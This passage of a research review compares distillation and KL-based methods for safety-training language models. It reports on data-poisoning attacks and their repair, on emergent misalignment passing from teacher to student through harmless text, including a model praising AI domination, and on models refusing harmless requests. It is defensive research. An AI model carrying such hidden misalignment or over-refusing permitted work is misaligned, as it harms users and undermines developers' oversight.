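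It also takes larger steps at the same learning rate. All the runs used one learning rate and a single pass over the data, so part of the gain may come from faster learning. Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss would show how much of it does.

### Training a model to follow a written policy

Weak supervision deals with labels that may be wrong, but a more common problem in safety training is that the labels don't exist yet. A company or regulator may publish a new policy long before anyone has collected examples of good and bad answers.

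*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model directly from a written policy. A strong language model uses the policy to write requests that would violate it. The student answers these requests without seeing the policy, and the teacher, a copy of the same model with the policy in its prompt, scores the student's tokens. The student minimises the reverse KL from the teacher, computed over the student's 256 most likely tokens. After training, the student should follow the policy without having it in the prompt.

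They argue for reverse KL because a safe model must avoid giving probability to unacceptable answers, but doesn't need to cover every acceptable one. For example, a model can lose variety by always refusing in the same words without becoming dangerous. Reverse KL seems to fit this requirement because it is zero-forcing.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. Attack success is an average over four tests with harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The next column is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model fully answered.

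| | Attacks that succeed, % | Harmless questions answered, % | General ability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| GRPO with a reward based on the policy | 7.5 | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

PolicyAlign resists attacks only slightly better than the other training methods, but it refuses fewer harmless questions. Results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were similar. PolicyAlign also made answers to legal, financial and medical requests less harmful.

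The choice of training requests mattered more than the choice of training method. Wu and colleagues keep the requests for which the student model assigns a much higher probability to its own answer than to the teacher's. With this selection, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on one jailbreak test and 16% on another. With randomly chosen requests, the rates rose to 26% and 28%. The rates for supervised fine-tuning were 14% and 18%, so PolicyAlign did better than supervised fine-tuning only with the selection step.

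The student also ended up safer than the initial teacher, which was the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. This is possible because the teacher is a moving average of the student, so it improves during training. This feedback between student and teacher can also cause entropy to collapse in self-distillation. Wu and colleagues trained for only 50 steps on general safety, which may have limited this risk.

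Their main experiments don't include a forward KL version, so they support the method as a whole but not the argument for its direction.

### Forward KL did better in a direct comparison

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison with a similar method in *EOPSA*. Their students are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that is given instructions about refusing harmful requests. The researchers trained each student on its own text with forward KL, reverse KL, a Jensen-Shannon divergence and a version that scores only the sampled tokens. Forward KL gave the best averages for both safety and reasoning, so they used it for their main experiments.

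This contradicts the argument that safety training naturally calls for reverse KL. A likely reason is that reverse KL is slow to restore answers the student rarely gives, such as refusals in a student that nearly always complies. Suppose the teacher refuses with a probability of 99% and the student with 1%, and the choice depends on a single token. Forward KL raises the refusal's score with a gradient of 0.98, and reverse KL with only 0.09. With the same teacher, reverse KL gives the larger gradient once the student refuses more than about 16% of the time.

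PolicyAlign's selection step favours requests on which the student and teacher differ most, and reverse KL is likely to be slowest on those requests. Switching to forward KL for the first few steps would be an easy way to test this explanation.

### Why the teacher's signal fades

Liu and colleagues mainly studied a different problem. When a student has written several paragraphs of a harmful answer, even a teacher instructed to refuse is likely to continue it. They measured this by having the student begin an answer and the teacher finish it. The share of finished answers that were safe, which they call the teacher rescue rate, dropped steeply as the student's part grew longer. Late in a harmful answer, the teacher may therefore reward the student for continuing it.

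Very short training texts also have a drawback. In the reverse test, the student continued safe beginnings written by the teacher. It was more likely to stay safe when those beginnings were longer. When training texts had a fixed length, average safety was 80% at 32 tokens, 85% at 512 and 83% at 1,024. Liu and colleagues therefore start with short texts and allow longer ones once the rescue rate reaches 75%. In their example run, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 steps.

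Much of the teacher's signal is also unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, and just over half of the divergence on those tokens came from punctuation, function words and other differences in style. The extra instructions change how the teacher writes as well as which requests it refuses. Liu and colleagues trained only on the tokens where the teacher turns towards refusal, which they found using a word list. For example, the teacher might start a sentence with "But" or "Wait" where the student would write "The". The table gives their results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

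| | Harmful requests resisted, % | Harmless requests refused, % | Reasoning, % | Tokens trained on per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 | – |
| All tokens | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 654 |
| Limited length | 86.1 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 473 |
| Safety tokens only | 89.2 | 7.4 | 61.2 | 9 |
| Both changes | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 7 |

Choosing the tokens helped more than limiting the length. Every version still made the model refuse more harmless requests. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the full method raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1.4% to 14.6%.

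Changing the direction of the KL would not restore the fading signal, because the problem is in the teacher's scores, as it was with the repetitive text in the *MiniLLM* experiments.

### Reusing a model that learned safety in pretraining

Safety training is easy to undo. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary maths problems can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Models stay safer after fine-tuning if their pretraining text included refusals and rewritten versions of harmful documents. But pretraining is expensive, and the available model of this kind, SafeLM, is weak at other tasks.

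In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on this robustness by distillation. The teacher was SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and each student was an ordinary model of the same size. The students also trained on a standard set of instructions and safe answers to preserve their general abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on school maths and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

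| | Attacks that succeed before maths training, % | After, % | General ability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM after standard safety training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary model after standard safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SafeLM as teacher, forward KL on teacher's text | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeLM as teacher, reverse KL on student's text | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy distillation | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |

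All the models looked safe before the maths training, so a developer who tested them only then would have missed the difference. On-policy distillation from SafeLM kept most of the benefit without the loss of ability. The same distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher gave no extra robustness, so the result depends on the teacher as well as the training method.

The two SafeLM students differ in both the direction of the KL and the source of the text, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Shang and colleagues credit the student's own text, which they say lets the teacher lower the probability of harmful words in contexts the student actually reaches. The on-policy student did become much less likely to use such words.

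Their results with larger Llama students suggest that reverse KL isn't essential. Those models tokenize text differently from SafeLM, so the researchers used a Jensen-Shannon divergence for the tokens the two vocabularies share and compared sorted lists of probabilities for the rest. After maths training, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter student and 11.9% against the 8-billion-parameter one. With standard safety training alone, the figures were 18.7% and 16.7%.

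The inherited robustness also has limits. When 10% of the later training data was harmful, attacks succeeded against the distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student 51% of the time, compared with 57% for standard safety training. At 20%, the advantage disappeared, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

### Repairing a compromised model

An attacker can also damage a model by hiding harmful examples in a dataset that teaches a useful skill. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to remove the harmful behaviour and keep the skill by using two teachers. The student learns from the original model on harmful prompts and from the compromised model, which has the skill, on ordinary task examples.

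Despite the title, the method is off-policy. The training text comes from a stored dataset and the algorithm never samples from the student, so the result is not evidence for on-policy distillation. The loss is a forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens, with all remaining tokens counted as one category. Guo and colleagues don't compare it with reverse KL.

The repair works well under favourable conditions. In one experiment, an attacker had trained Llama 2 7B to write database queries and to answer harmful requests, which it did 62% of the time. The repair reduced this to 2.4% and slightly raised accuracy on the queries, from 61.1% to 62.6%. These figures apply when the defender repairs and tests the model with its normal chat format. When the researchers switched to a format without the usual chat markers, the repaired model answered 19.7% of the harmful requests.

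They treat that rebound as a general weakness of such repairs. But the original model, before any attack, answered 18.6% of harmful requests in the same bare format. The student had therefore become almost exactly as safe as its teacher, and no choice of KL direction would have made the teacher safer. The other repair methods they tested did worse in that format, answering between 22% and 42% of harmful requests.

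Using a compromised model as one of the teachers could make the student less safe, so Guo and colleagues tried replacing it with a clean model that had learned only the database task. The student was no safer. This is reassuring for the kinds of harmful request included in the repair, but it doesn't show what happens to bad behaviour that neither the repair data nor the tests cover.

### Misalignment that passes through harmless text

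A teacher can pass on bad behaviour even when none of the training text contains it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model came to prefer owls after training on plain sequences of numbers generated by a teacher fine-tuned to love owls. They call this subliminal learning.

A student can inherit its teacher's misbehaviour even through on-policy distillation, where it never trains on anything the teacher wrote. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, May 2026) showed this using misaligned teachers, created by fine-tuning ordinary chat models on harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. Each student started from the same ordinary model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts. The on-policy version used the sampled form of reverse KL, so the teacher only scored the student's own tokens.

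For Llama 3.1 8B, the teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The students' rates were as follows.

| | Trained on varied prompts, % | Trained on maths prompts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Forward KL on teacher's text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Reverse KL on student's text | 67.2 | 24.5 |

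On the varied prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than supervised fine-tuning and nearly as much as matching the teacher's full distribution. On-policy distillation and full-distribution matching differ in KL direction, source of text and amount of information per token, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

To test whether the teacher was just reinforcing occasional bad answers from the student, Askin and colleagues used another model to remove the student's misaligned answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the text. The misalignment transferred just as strongly, so the probabilities the teacher assigns to ordinary words in harmless answers must carry enough information to change the student. This is plausibly because the student and teacher started with the same weights, so matching the teacher on almost any text also moves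 the student's weights towards the teacher's.

The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined where it appeared. With a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, a Qwen3 student had an average misalignment rate of 52.8% when trained on that teacher's text and 51.7% when trained on text from a model misaligned on summarising sports articles. With the sports model as the teacher, the rates were 16.4% when the student was trained on the sports model's text and 12.8% when it was trained on the medical model's text.

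These findings matter for developers who merge specialist models into one student, because the specialists often start as copies of the same model. Screening the prompts and the student's answers would not be enough if one specialist had picked up a bad trait.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

The misaligned teachers in those experiments are an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour. In the best-known case, a model trained only to write insecure code began to praise AI domination and extremist politics. Askin and colleagues found that the misbehaviour spreads more easily between topics than between kinds of task. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write misleading medical summaries.

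A KL penalty towards the original model is an obvious defence, but its effect depends on the prompts used to compute it. If the trainer uses only the narrow fine-tuning prompts, the penalty opposes the intended learning and does not directly limit changes in behaviour elsewhere. Using a broad set of other prompts would limit those changes while leaving the model mostly free to learn the narrow task.

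The closest evidence comes from the opposite experiment, in which Askin and colleagues distilled an aligned teacher into models that were already misaligned, using varied harmless prompts. Reverse KL on the student's own text brought misalignment back down close to the original level, as did both methods that train on the teacher's text. Minimising the reverse KL from an aligned model is the same as applying a KL penalty with no competing objective, so the result suggests that a penalty on broad prompts contains enough information to keep a model aligned.

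It doesn't show how strong the penalty would have to be while the narrow training is still working against it, or how much of the new skill the model would lose. *In-training defenses against emergent misalignment in language models* (Kaczér et al., 2025) studies defences applied during fine-tuning. A useful test would compare forward and reverse penalties on the same broad prompts, matched for success on the narrow task. There is a good theoretical case for reverse KL here, provided the misaligned answers appear in the samples.

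### Rare bad outputs

That proviso is serious for very rare behaviour. A model that does something terrible once in a million responses will do it about a thousand times in a billion conversations. But a training run that samples 512 responses per step for 200 steps has only a 10% chance of producing it at least once. If the bad output never appears, neither a reward nor a reverse KL loss estimated from those samples can lower its probability directly. The probability may still fall because training improves similar responses, but nothing guarantees this.

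The problem gets worse as training makes bad outputs rarer. In a simple softmax model with a fixed reward, the gradient on a bad output's logit is proportional to how often the model produces that output. Halving the output's probability therefore takes about 100 times as many steps when it occurs once in 10,000 responses as when it occurs once in 100.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, deal with this by training a second model to find bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, gives the second model the target

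σ(y) ∝ q(y) exp(−b r(y)),

where q is the main model, r is the reward and b is a positive constant. This is a tilted distribution with the sign of the reward reversed, so it favours responses that the reward model dislikes but the main model might still produce. If a one-in-a-million response scores 14/b lower than everything else, it makes up about 55% of this target. The main model trains on its own samples in the usual way, and an extra loss lowers the probability of the responses that the second model finds. The target changes with the main model, so the search moves on to whatever bad outputs remain.

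Zhao and colleagues train the second model with forward KL. They can't sample from the target σ directly, so they use weighted samples from the second model. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning would minimise the reverse KL from the same target, and that finding one or a few modes may be good enough when the aim is to write good answers. But a model used to search for bad answers would leave other kinds in place if it kept finding the same kind.

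The researchers illustrate RePULSe with a small GPT-2 model that completes the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which is short enough to calculate the exact probability that a completion contains a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was almost the same. RePULSe made half as many updates because it needs about twice as many samples for each one and every method was given the same total number of samples. In larger experiments, RePULSe also gave a better balance between average reward and bad outputs and made models more robust to adversarial prompts.

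The method can only find bad answers that the reward model gives low scores. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, the second model will avoid that answer and the main model will learn to produce it more often. The weighting also becomes unreliable when the second model is far from its target, so a kind of failure that neither model samples can remain after training.
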